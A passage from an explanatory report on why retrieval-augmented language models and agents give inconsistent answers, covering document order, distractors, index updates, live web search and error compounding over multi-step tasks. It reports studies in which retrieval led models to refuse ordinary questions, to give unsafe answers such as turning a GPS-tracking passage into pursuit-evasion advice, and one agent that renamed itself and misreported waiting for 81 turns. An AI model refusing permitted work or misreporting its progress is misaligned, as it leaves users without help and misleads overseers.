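| 5 | 83.4 | 0.426 |

The search kept improving as passages were added, but the answers got worse after the third. This decline may not apply to current models, because Muthyam used a small, older one that could read only 512 tokens. With five passages, the average input was 470 tokens, so the software must have truncated some of the longer prompts. The question came after the passages, so truncation may have removed it.

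Hamman and colleagues found a milder trade-off with their trained 8-billion-parameter model. Increasing the number of passages from 5 to 15 raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 59% to 61%, but lowered agreement between answers to paraphrased questions from 59.3% to 56.1%. They attribute the drop to the extra irrelevant material, which gives the answers more ways to differ.

Splitting documents into passages can also lose information before any search takes place. In Muthyam's tests, 80-token passages made 23 of the 500 questions unanswerable, because the software had split the answer between passages or discarded a short leftover piece containing it. With 140-token passages, only three questions became unanswerable.

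### The order of the documents

The order of retrieved documents can change a model's answer. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on 1,000 questions with five documents each, keeping the document with the answer in a fixed position and rearranging the other four. With Llama-3-8B, rearranging them could produce a wrong answer for 51% of the questions when the document with the answer came first, and for 84% when it came last. The inputs were under 1,000 tokens long, so very long text did not cause the errors.

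These figures seem to count a question if any of the orders produces an error, which makes them a worst case. A single random shuffle did much less damage, lowering the accuracy of six other methods by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

If the index and query stay the same, the retriever normally returns documents in the same order, so order adds variation only when something else changes the ranking. In the airline example, slightly rewording the query moved last year's policy above the current one. Even if the system passes both policies to the model, the model may respond differently depending on which comes first.

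Zhang and colleagues trained models to depend less on the order. For each question, they ran the model on all 120 orders, stopped just before it wrote an answer, and recorded its hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model uses to choose its next token. Orders that lead to the same answer tend to produce similar hidden states. The team grouped similar states and had the model write one answer per group, which took much less work than writing and checking 120 answers.

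The team used these answers to build pairs for preference training, which makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. When some document orders gave the right answer and others a wrong one, they marked the right answer as preferred. When every order failed and no document contained the answer, they marked "I don't know" as preferred. When every order failed but the documents did contain the answer, they marked the correct answer as preferred and "I don't know" as rejected.

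Averaged over three datasets and two retrievers, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 48.1% to 50.3% for Qwen3-8B. Part of the gain came from preference training alone, without the work on document order. In one comparison, with Llama on Natural Questions, accuracy was 40.8% before training, 44.8% after ordinary preference training and 48.1% with the full method.

The trained Llama model was still sensitive to document order. Rearranging the documents could produce an error for 28% of questions when the right document came first and 73% when it came last. The model also declined to answer only 22% of the time when the documents held no answer and the original model couldn't answer either.

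### Distracting and contradictory documents

A document can be on the right subject and still make the answer worse. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 1,000 ordinary questions from an existing benchmark. The models answered 4% to 10% of the questions correctly without documents, and 82% to 92% with the right evidence. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 33% when the researchers mixed in distracting documents and limited the useful evidence. The test doesn't separate the effect of the distractors from that of having less evidence, but the mixture is probably closer to what a real search returns.

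Contradictory documents are harder to detect because the retriever measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it agrees with the others. Two versions of a refund policy would both match a refund question well, even if one allows 30 days and the other 14. In *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, González and Díaz (2026) built several test collections, some with deliberate flaws. The collection whose passages matched the questions most closely had the lowest average score for agreement between the answers and their evidence.

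In several of one study's tests, the final answer was correct even though the retrieved passages contradicted each other. An operator who checks only the answers would not notice the contradiction, and a small change in ranking might later lead the model to base its answer on the other passage. The study covered only 100 combinations of question and collection, and the same model wrote the answers and scored their agreement with the evidence.

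A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. For example, the model may have learned an airline's old refund rule from a travel website, while the index contains the new one. González and Díaz cite earlier research showing that models differ in whether they follow the document or their training when the two conflict. Zhang and colleagues observed that a model may ignore the right document even when it comes first, and give an answer that contradicts it.

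An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, told eleven models to use only the retrieved documents and found that they frequently added knowledge from their training anyway. Models can also fail to use what they know. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Gemma-3-12B harmful questions, it answered 26% correctly without documents, but only 2% with unrelated documents about subjects such as gardens. In many responses with unrelated documents, the model replied that the documents lacked the information, although it had answered some of the same questions without them.

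### Harmless documents and refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but often test these refusals without retrieved text. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to their eleven models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight models were much less safe with the passages. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, so unsafe passages could not explain most of the increase in unsafe answers. With safe passages alone, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers changed least, rising from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe passages.

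An and colleagues found that models sometimes use harmless information in harmful ways. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on escaping pursuit. They suspect this happens because a request to summarise documents doesn't resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled the documents more closely and found a smaller effect. They tested five models with no documents and with three kinds of document set: one containing the harmful answer, one on the same topic without the answer, and one on unrelated safe subjects. All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. Documents on the same topic clearly made Qwen-2.5-7B less safe, but had little or no harmful effect on the other four. Unrelated documents produced the safest responses, so longer input alone can't explain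 why the models became less safe.

The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. They may also disagree because passages judged safe in the earlier study still contained useful facts, as the GPS passage did. Both studies show that a model's refusal rate without documents does not reliably predict how it behaves with them.

Retrieval can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes cases where harmful text in the retrieved documents led models to decline ordinary questions. A model might refuse to help a customer because of a passage the customer never saw. Text written to manipulate the model is a separate and more serious problem.

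### When is retrieval worth the added variation?

Retrieval usually improves accuracy by much more than these effects reduce it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answered 22% of Natural Questions correctly without documents and 51% with them. On TriviaQA, which asks about better-known facts, accuracy rose from 46% to 70%. It rose less on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, going from 20% to 26% or 33% depending on the retriever.

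The size of the gain depends on what the model already knows and how well the search works. Let $h$ be the chance that the search finds the right passage, $r$ the model's accuracy when it does, and $d$ its accuracy when the search fails. The accuracy with retrieval is then

$$a = hr + (1-h)d$$

Suppose the search finds the right passage 80% of the time, and the model answers correctly in 90% of those cases and 20% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. The search would therefore improve answers about an airline's internal rules, which the model might otherwise guess correctly 5% of the time, but reduce accuracy on well-known facts that the model already gets right 95% of the time.

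Retrieval can also reduce variation. A model that doesn't know a fact has to guess, and its guess may change with the wording of the question. If every wording retrieves the same clear passage, the answers become more accurate and more consistent. This happened for many of the questions in Ganesh and colleagues' tests.

Retrieval is most useful when the model lacks the information and the index has one current document that answers the question. It is less useful when the index holds several versions of the same policy, because a small change in wording can change which version the model follows.

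## How much of the variation comes from retrieval and how much from sampling?

When an airline assistant approves a refund in one run and refuses it in the next, it may have retrieved different documents or sampled a different answer from the same documents. An operator who wants more consistent answers needs to know how much each contributes to the variation, because the remedies are different.

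### Splitting the variance

Suppose the same question $q$ can bring back different sets of documents, for example because the model samples its own search queries. The chance that the system gives answer X is then a sum over every possible set $D$:

$$P(X \mid q) = \sum_D P(D \mid q)\,P(X \mid q, D)$$

Let X be "refund approved". The retriever returns set A, which contains the current policy, 70% of the time, and the model approves the refund in 90% of those runs. It returns set B, which contains last year's policy, the other 30% of the time, and the model approves the refund in 20% of those runs. The overall chance of approval is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

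A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$. This is zero when every run gives the same result and highest, at 0.25, when the results are evenly split. Doubling the variance gives the chance that two runs disagree. Here the variance is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214, so two runs disagree about 43% of the time.

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, divides this number between the two causes. If $Y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, then

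$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid D)]}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid D])}_{\text{retrieval}}$$

Sampling and retrieval contribute almost equally to the variance in this example. The sampling part is the average variance within the sets, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.111. The retrieval part is the average squared distance between each set's approval rate and the overall rate, 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.69)² + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.69)² = 0.103.

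Greedy decoding removes the sampling part, which is about half the variance, but the total barely changes because the retrieval part doubles. If greedy decoding always produces the likelier answer, the model approves every refund when it reads set A and refuses every refund when it reads set B. The chance of approval becomes 0.7 and the variance 0.21, all of it from retrieval. With sampling, the model sometimes gave the less likely answer, which brought the approval rates for the two sets closer together.

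| Change to the system | Chance of approval | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.214 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| Always retrieve set A | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Always retrieve set B | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Greedy decoding, always set A | 1.00 | 0 |

Greedy decoding can increase the variance. If the two document sets were equally likely and led to approval 95% and 45% of the time, the overall chance of approval would be 70% and the variance 0.21. Greedy decoding would always approve with the first set and always refuse with the second, so the chance would fall to 50% and the variance would rise to 0.25. Fixing the documents works better in the refund example, but if the system always retrieves set B, it becomes steadier by refusing four out of five eligible customers.

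### What happens when the index grows

When an airline adds documents to its index, it changes what the retriever returns, even if the model, prompt and settings stay the same. The collection a system can search at a given time is its corpus snapshot. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) measured how changing the snapshot affects the answers, beyond the variation that sampling causes.

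The researchers used an index of FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, divided into seven parts called shards. They put 400 questions from Natural Questions to a system that could search only one shard, and then to the same system with all seven. Each time, the retriever passed its top eight documents to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which answered each question twice. The researchers also ran every search twice and got the same documents both times, so any difference between two answers to the same question from the same shards could only come from the model.

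Simply counting changed answers would exaggerate the effect of the index. Even with the same snapshot, 74.8% of paired answers differed in their wording, compared with 81.2% across snapshots. The researchers therefore had a language model judge which answers meant the same thing, without telling it which snapshot they came from, and subtracted the ordinary disagreement. For each question $i$, they calculated

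$$w_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[k(L_a, L_b) + k(H_a, H_b)\right]$$

$$c_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{r,s \in \{a,b\}} k(L_r, H_s)$$

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i - c_i)$$

Here $L_a$ and $L_b$ are the two answers from the smaller index, $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the two from the larger one, and $k$ is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. So $w_i$ is the agreement within snapshots, and $c_i$ is the agreement across them. Ning and Li call the average gap between the two, $\hat{D}$, excess answer churn.

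When asked for the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the model answered "Devastator" both times with one shard and "Executor" both times with seven. Agreement is 1 within snapshots ($w_i$) and 0 across them ($c_i$), so this question adds the maximum of 1. If only three of the four answers had agreed, $w_i$ and $c_i$ would both be 0.5 and the question would add nothing, since a single odd answer could easily be chance.

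Across the 400 questions, two answers to the same question disagreed in meaning 10.9% of the time when they came from the same snapshot and 21.1% of the time when they came from different snapshots. If half of all requests went to the old index and half to the new one, as might happen during a gradual rollout, two answers to the same question would disagree about 16% of the time. Sampling would account for roughly two-thirds of that disagreement, and the change of index for the rest.

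| Test | Excess churn (points) | 95% interval | Change in exact-match accuracy (points) | Stable flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, V4 Flash | 10.25 | 7.2 to 13.4 | −1.5 | 40 of 400 |
| TriviaQA, V4 Flash | 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.5 | +1.25 | 5 of 200 |
| Natural Questions, V4 Pro | 8.75 | 4.0 to 14.3 | +3.0 | 6 of 100 |

Most of the changes in answers did not show up in average accuracy. Of the 800 pairs of answers from the two snapshots, 46 went from matching the expected answer to not matching it, and 34 went the other way. The difference of 12 accounts for the whole 1.5-point drop. Another 155 pairs changed from one non-matching answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Some of those answers were reasonable. For a question about the top three horses in the Grand National that named no year, the model gave the 2013 result with one shard and the 2019 result with seven.

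Of the 10.25-point excess, 10 points came from 40 of the 400 questions. In these stable flips, the two answers from each snapshot agreed with each other but with neither answer from the other snapshot. A user who asked such a question twice after the update would get the same answer both times, with no sign that it had changed since the week before. For 35 of the 40, none of the four answers matched the expected one, so these flips did not affect accuracy. Some flips were improvements. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the series *Line of Duty*, the model replied "unknown" both times with one shard and gave the right actor both times with seven.

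Most answers stayed the same even though the retrieved documents changed almost completely. The two snapshots shared only 1.2 of their top eight documents on average, and for 28% of questions they shared none. A likely reason is that the model had learned many of the answers in training. Its exact-match accuracy was 17.6% without any documents and 15.1% with the full index. Changing an index of facts absent from its training data, such as an airline's internal rules, might therefore change more of the answers.

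The size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. The shards always came in the same order, so the result could depend on the content of those particular pages. Six questions flipped when the index grew from one shard to three and flipped back at seven, so growth didn't push answers steadily in one direction. Both models come from DeepSeek, and the replication with V4 Pro also changed the software that served the model. Language models did all the judging, although an OpenAI model agreed with 95.7% of a sample of 1,400 judgements. The most important limitation is that the system searched only once, using the user's exact question. An agent might correct a difference by searching again, or it might build on it.

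### When the model chooses its own searches

Sampling can change which documents an agent retrieves, even when the index stays fixed. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a deployed system that answers questions from product documentation and decides what to search for and how often. They ran 739 questions ten times each, with the model, tools, documents and settings fixed. A language model compared every pair of runs for each question and judged that 8,092 pairs, about a quarter, gave different answers. The researchers then looked for the first step at which the two runs in a pair differed.

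| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Searches | 43.9 |
| Final answer only | 18.0 |
| Written reasoning | 17.0 |
| Number of steps | 12.2 |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9 |
| Other | 3.0 |

The most common difference was the number of searches in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the differing pairs. For a question about admin and usage reporting, one run started with four searches, some about audit logs, while another started with three about types of report. The right page turned up in all ten runs for 50.9% of questions, and in at least one run for 69.4%.

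The document collection never changed, so the randomness almost certainly came from the model, with a possible contribution from server arithmetic, even though retrieval looks like the main source of variation here. The 43.9% figure shows where a designer might intervene, for instance by fixing the number of first-round searches with a rule, though nobody has yet tested that on this system. The method also attributes each disagreement entirely to the earliest difference between runs, even if that difference was harmless and a later one changed the answer, and the shares depend on how different two queries must be to count. In 185 pairs, the runs followed the same steps, including identical searches, and still contradicted each other on a fact. For example, one answer stated that production sandboxes can't be reset, and another that they can, with caution.

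*The Wisdom of the Loudest*, an audit of Reddit's AI search, points even more strongly to retrieval. When two runs used identical sources, their answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of pairs for large communities and 74.8% for small ones. When the sources differed, the answers were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs for large communities. The audit concludes that essentially all the variation begins with retrieval. However, its test for "nearly identical" is strict, and two answers that drew the same advice from different posts could fail it.

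In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in these agents, which search repeatedly and write a report with citations. The team used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query, and finished within 50 hours so that the web had little time to change. They sampled one step at a time (writing queries, summarising pages, or reasoning about the summaries) and kept the others at temperature zero. Averaged over their settings, two runs gave different answers 41% of the time when the agent sampled its queries, 45% when it sampled its summaries and 49% when it sampled its reasoning.

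The differences are modest and come from only 20 questions. But the agent also varied less in which sources it cited than in which facts it reported. Citations scored 0.44 and findings 0.76 on a scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (no overlap), so the agent often drew different facts from similar sources. Reddit's tool probably varies less in this way, because it writes a single summary of posts it has already selected. How variation divides between retrieval and sampling therefore depends on how much the model decides after it receives the question and before it answers.

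### What live web search adds

A company controls its own index, but nobody controls the web. If $W$ stands for the state of the web and the search engine on a given day, the variance has three parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid D, W)]}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(E[Y \mid D, W] \mid W)]}_{\text{retrieval on one day}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid W])}_{\text{change over time}}$$

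Ten runs in one afternoon can reveal the variation from sampling and retrieval, but almost nothing about change over time. A tester has to repeat the runs on different days to measure that change.

The search engine is one source of variation. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which tests agents that use the commercial search service Tavily, notes that the same query can return different extracts, rankings and websites on different days. Pages appear and change, and the company can update its ranking without telling anyone. Researchers therefore can't repeat an earlier run exactly, although two runs may take different paths and both find the answer.

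Web pages also disappear, so an auditor who wants to know why an agent gave some answer last year may find that the page the agent used no longer exists. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. According to the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), its Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the pages in Pew's study that are otherwise inaccessible.

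Tests built on live websites go out of date for the same reason. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within one year. For *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 543 web tasks, but many no longer worked, and they kept 56 that their agents could still complete. They add that even a different advertisement on each visit changes the agent's context and can alter its next step. In *WebFovea* (2026), a test of 100 tasks on live sites, 13 reference answers were out of date or used a different definition from the site's, and the researchers' network couldn't reach 16 of the sites. Scores on such tests may therefore fall for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

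To deal with part of this problem, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) count an answer in *LongSearchEval* as unverifiable instead of wrong if the agent cites a page that is temporarily unavailable or blocks automated visitors. They also report a second score that counts all such answers as right.

Commercial search products change their sources a great deal, even over short periods. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) used the Jaccard score to measure how much the cited websites overlapped across repeated runs of the same query. Perplexity repeated its sources most, with a typical score of about 0.5, followed by SearchGPT at about 0.4 and Gemini at about 0.3. These scores did not depend on the number of sites in an answer. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave a commercial research agent the same prompt ten times. The median overlap between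 two reports was about 0.12 for the organisations and other entities they named, and just over 0.01 for the exact pages they cited.

In that product, the sources varied more than the content, whereas Zhai and colleagues found the reverse with steady search. The comparison is loose because the agents and tasks were different and a single prompt is very little evidence. Different sources can also support the same statement, but the reports shared so few citations that a reader who checks those in one report still has almost all of those in the next left to check.

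### What frozen corpora help with, and what they hide

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by saving a fixed collection of pages and letting agents search only that. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) did this for BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that originally required live browsing. Human annotators checked the saved documents, which include misleading ones as well as those that support the answer. Because every agent searches the same collection, a researcher can change only the retriever or only the model and see what each contributes.

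Saving a test's web pages late can be a problem because some may already be gone. *UniACE* (2026) moved all of BrowseComp to a local collection and had saved pages for 830 questions, but the original pages for others had expired or become inaccessible. It used agents based on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to find new pages that answered the remaining questions. This repaired the test, but it may also have favoured pages that those two models find easily.

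Results seem to vary less on a frozen corpus than on the live web. In *QRAE* (2026), two search agents each ran five times on several benchmarks. The standard deviation of their success rates was 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a frozen corpus, and 1.8 to 3.1 on XBench-DeepSearch, where they searched the live web. The two benchmarks have different questions, so live search may explain only part of the gap.

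Skills learned on a frozen corpus can also carry over to live search. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained two versions of a search agent for one pass through the training data, one on a local copy of Wikipedia and the other with live Google results. The live-trained version was only 1.88 percentage points more accurate on average across five benchmarks, and it took 13 times as long to train.

A frozen corpus removes change over time from the measurement, but a deployed agent still encounters it. Stale information is especially easy to miss in such a test. If the corpus contains last year's refund policy and the answer key dates from the same day as the corpus, an agent that quotes the old policy gets full marks. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025), which uses a test environment of about 11 million saved web pages, describes such an environment as a transitional stage between training a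 model and using it on the internet.

Saved pages also load every time. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added simulated network errors, server failures and unexpected pop-ups to three existing tests of web agents, and success rates dropped significantly. An agent can therefore look steady in a controlled test partly because the test leaves out such failures.

A company with its own index can combine the two approaches. It can keep the old snapshot, build the new one beside it, and run the same questions on both several times before switching over. Ning and Li recommend this kind of comparison for every update that affects retrieval, with a person reviewing the important flips in the answers. An operator whose agent searches the live web has no old snapshot to compare with, unless the harness saved the pages the agent read.

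## Why do small differences grow when the model works in steps?

If an agent words a search slightly differently in one run, it may get different documents back. Those documents stay in the context and influence the next tool call, and the result of that call is added to the context too. Two runs that start from the same request can therefore have less and less in common, even if the tools and the collection being searched never change.

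### From one changed word to a different action

Suppose a customer writes to the airline, "My flight on Friday got cancelled, so I took the train. Can I have my money back?" The airline gives a full refund when it cancels a flight, but only a voucher, minus a fee, when a customer gives up a ticket. The agent handles this message twice, and its first search differs by one word between the two runs.

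| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | "cancelled flight refund" | "cancelled ticket refund" |
| Top document | Rules for flights the airline cancels | Rules for tickets customers cancel |
| Next lookup | Status of Friday's flight | Fare conditions of the ticket |
| Result | The airline cancelled the flight | No refund, €60 cancellation fee |
| Action | Refunds €240 | Issues a €180 voucher and closes the case |

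Both queries are reasonable, and each later step makes sense given what is in the context. In run B, the agent has little reason to check the flight's status, because the document it found is about customers who cancel. Issuing the voucher also changes the airline's records. If the customer complains the next day, the agent will find a closed case marked as a customer cancellation and may accept that as fact.

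Many differences don't grow like this. If both queries had found the same document, the runs would probably have continued the same way. Run B could also have recovered if the agent always checked the flight's status before settling a claim.

### Uncertainty that a step inherits

In the example, the agent may be quite sure of its last step in both runs, although the runs end differently. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that arises at the current step from the uncertainty it inherits from earlier ones. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. For a task $x$ and a decision $y_t$ at step $t$,

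$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{current step}} + \underbrace{I(y_t;\, y_{1:t-1} \mid x)}_{\text{inherited}}$$

The current-step part is the average uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The inherited part, called mutual information, is the amount by which knowing those decisions reduces the uncertainty.

Suppose the agent searches for "flight" in half its runs and "ticket" in the other half, and pays a refund in 90% of runs after "flight" and 10% after "ticket". It pays in half of all runs, so the total uncertainty about whether it pays is 1 bit. Once the query is known, the split is 90–10, which has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the choice of query accounts for the other 0.53 bits. A tester who reran only the agent's last step would see the same decision nine times out of ten, and would overestimate how predictable the whole run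 is.

Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require trying every combination of earlier decisions, so Duan and colleagues estimate it. At each step, the model writes ten possible decisions and the run continues from one of them. The more the other nine differ from it, the more uncertainty the method passes on to later steps.

They tested whether the resulting score could predict failure, using five models on Linux tasks and on questions that required several Wikipedia searches. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a failed task gets a higher uncertainty score than a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the Linux tasks, UProp averaged 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best method that scored each step separately. On StrategyQA, one of the question sets, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067,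 depending on the model.

Early in a run, much of the uncertainty came from the current step, but after the first few steps most of it was inherited from earlier ones. The inherited part grows partly because the method adds a contribution for every earlier step. The method also compares decisions by their wording, so a harmless rephrasing counts as uncertainty. The tested models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, are old. The framework also leaves out changes in the index or on the web.

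Some steps also matter more than others. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes an alternative, SAUP, that gives more weight to pivotal steps. For the refund agent, SAUP would give the first search more weight than the wording of the apology.

### Where do runs start to differ?

Yagubyan's experiment with simulated office tools also shows where a model's own choices diverge. To compare the order of tools in two runs, Yagubyan counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other:

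$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

If one run searches, looks up a contact and sends an email, while another skips the lookup, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average over all tasks and models was 0.87. The arguments of the calls were less similar, at 0.69, but their variation had no clear link to failure. The argument score also falls when two runs use different tools at the same step, so it partly reflects the choice of tool.

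When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps. This figure may not apply to longer tasks, because even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so the first two steps were often most of the run.

Vague requests made the runs differ more. Agreement in arguments was 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Agreement in tool order fell from 0.89 to 0.79. The model has little to decide when asked to book a half-hour design review with Bob at 2pm on 2 March, but it can start preparing for tomorrow's meetings with the calendar, the inbox or the contact list, and what it finds there affects what it does next.

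Ambiguity affected the arguments more than the choice of model did, but only four of the 19 tasks were ambiguous. The models were already old when the study appeared in April 2026, so current agents may well be more consistent.

An early difference isn't necessarily the one that causes a failure. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models on longer tasks, which took about 20 rounds of tool calls, and each model ran each task three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in most of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one being analysed. Lee then compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

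Successful runs stayed closer to the list of tools than unsuccessful ones, but the gap was not statistically clear in the first half of the run. It became clear by the three-quarter point and was largest at the end. When an agent called a tool outside the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the list too. The calculation accounted for runs that used unusual tools throughout, so those runs alone can't explain this increase.

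Lee concludes that agents drift gradually into failure rather than failing because of a single early mistake. The evidence for drift is good, but it doesn't rule out early mistakes, because Lee's measure records only the names of tools. Both refund runs begin with the same search tool, so the measure would not detect the changed word that led to the voucher.

### Does 99% per step leave 37% after 100 steps?

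A common calculation treats each step as an independent chance to fail. If every step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is

$$P = p^n$$

With 99% per step, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, so only 37% of 100-step runs would succeed. With 99.9% per step, about 90% would. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps $H$ an agent can complete with a success rate of $s$:

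$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. An improvement that hardly shows on a test of single steps can therefore make an agent useful for tasks ten times as long.

The formula holds only if the chance of an error stays the same whatever happened before, and if a single error ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues assumed both to simplify the calculation, then tested the first with an easy task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

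To find out why, the researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they put in the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models did better when a long history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. This is probably because models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

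Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when all their previous answers were wrong. The effect may therefore be weaker in current agents, most of which reason before they act. But reasoning can't by itself undo an action that has changed the agent's surroundings. After the refund agent issues the wrong voucher, later lookups will return the wrong record.

Errors also cluster in realistic tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and bioinformatics. For the first two areas, they had labels marking each step as right or wrong.

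| Area | Next step wrong after a right step (%) | Next step wrong after a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0 | 40.4 |
| Computer use | 5.3 | 58.1 |

These figures contradict the independence condition, but clustering can make the formula too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. If the software engineering rates applied throughout a long run, about one step in 21 would be wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, only 0.7% of 100-step runs would be free of errors. With clustering, almost 5% would be, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

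The table probably overstates how much one error causes the next. Hard tasks produce more errors throughout, so errors appear together even if none leads to another. Lee's comparison within runs largely avoids this problem and still finds that deviations carry over, though it measures tool choices rather than mistakes.

### Repairing mistakes and building on them

Rahman and colleagues found that agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use.

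The difference seems to come mainly from the feedback an agent gets. In software engineering, agents failed to notice the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages often exposed it. Agents using a terminal usually noticed that something was wrong, but had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven.

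If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any harm, the simple formula becomes

$$P = \left[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

With 99% accuracy at each of 100 steps, repairing 19% of errors would raise the success rate from 37% to 44%, and repairing 72% would raise it to 76%. This is a rough illustration, since Rahman and colleagues measured how many runs recovered, not how many errors the agents repaired. Still, it suggests that clear feedback can matter as much as a more accurate model. A payment tool that accepts any valid amount gives no such feedback, so the refund agent would get the same confirmation for a wrong payment as for a right one.

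Agents can also ignore feedback they receive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the original error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. On the larger of the paper's two datasets, the original error typically came 18% of the way through the run. Other research has found that coding agents also make their first errors early.

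When the agents did change their plan, they usually tried a different next step but kept the false belief behind the problem. None of their responses completely removed the error. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. A Claude model did the annotation, and it placed the original error within one step of a human label in 59% of the runs where the team could compare them.

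Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It had enough information to see the mistake but never checked whom it had asked.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

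Researchers have also tried to answer this question using only success rates. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work could explain METR's results. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

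Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after further analyses suggested that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. If so, models would complete long tasks more often than the simple formula predicts. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the apparent decline could come from mixing easy and hard tasks.

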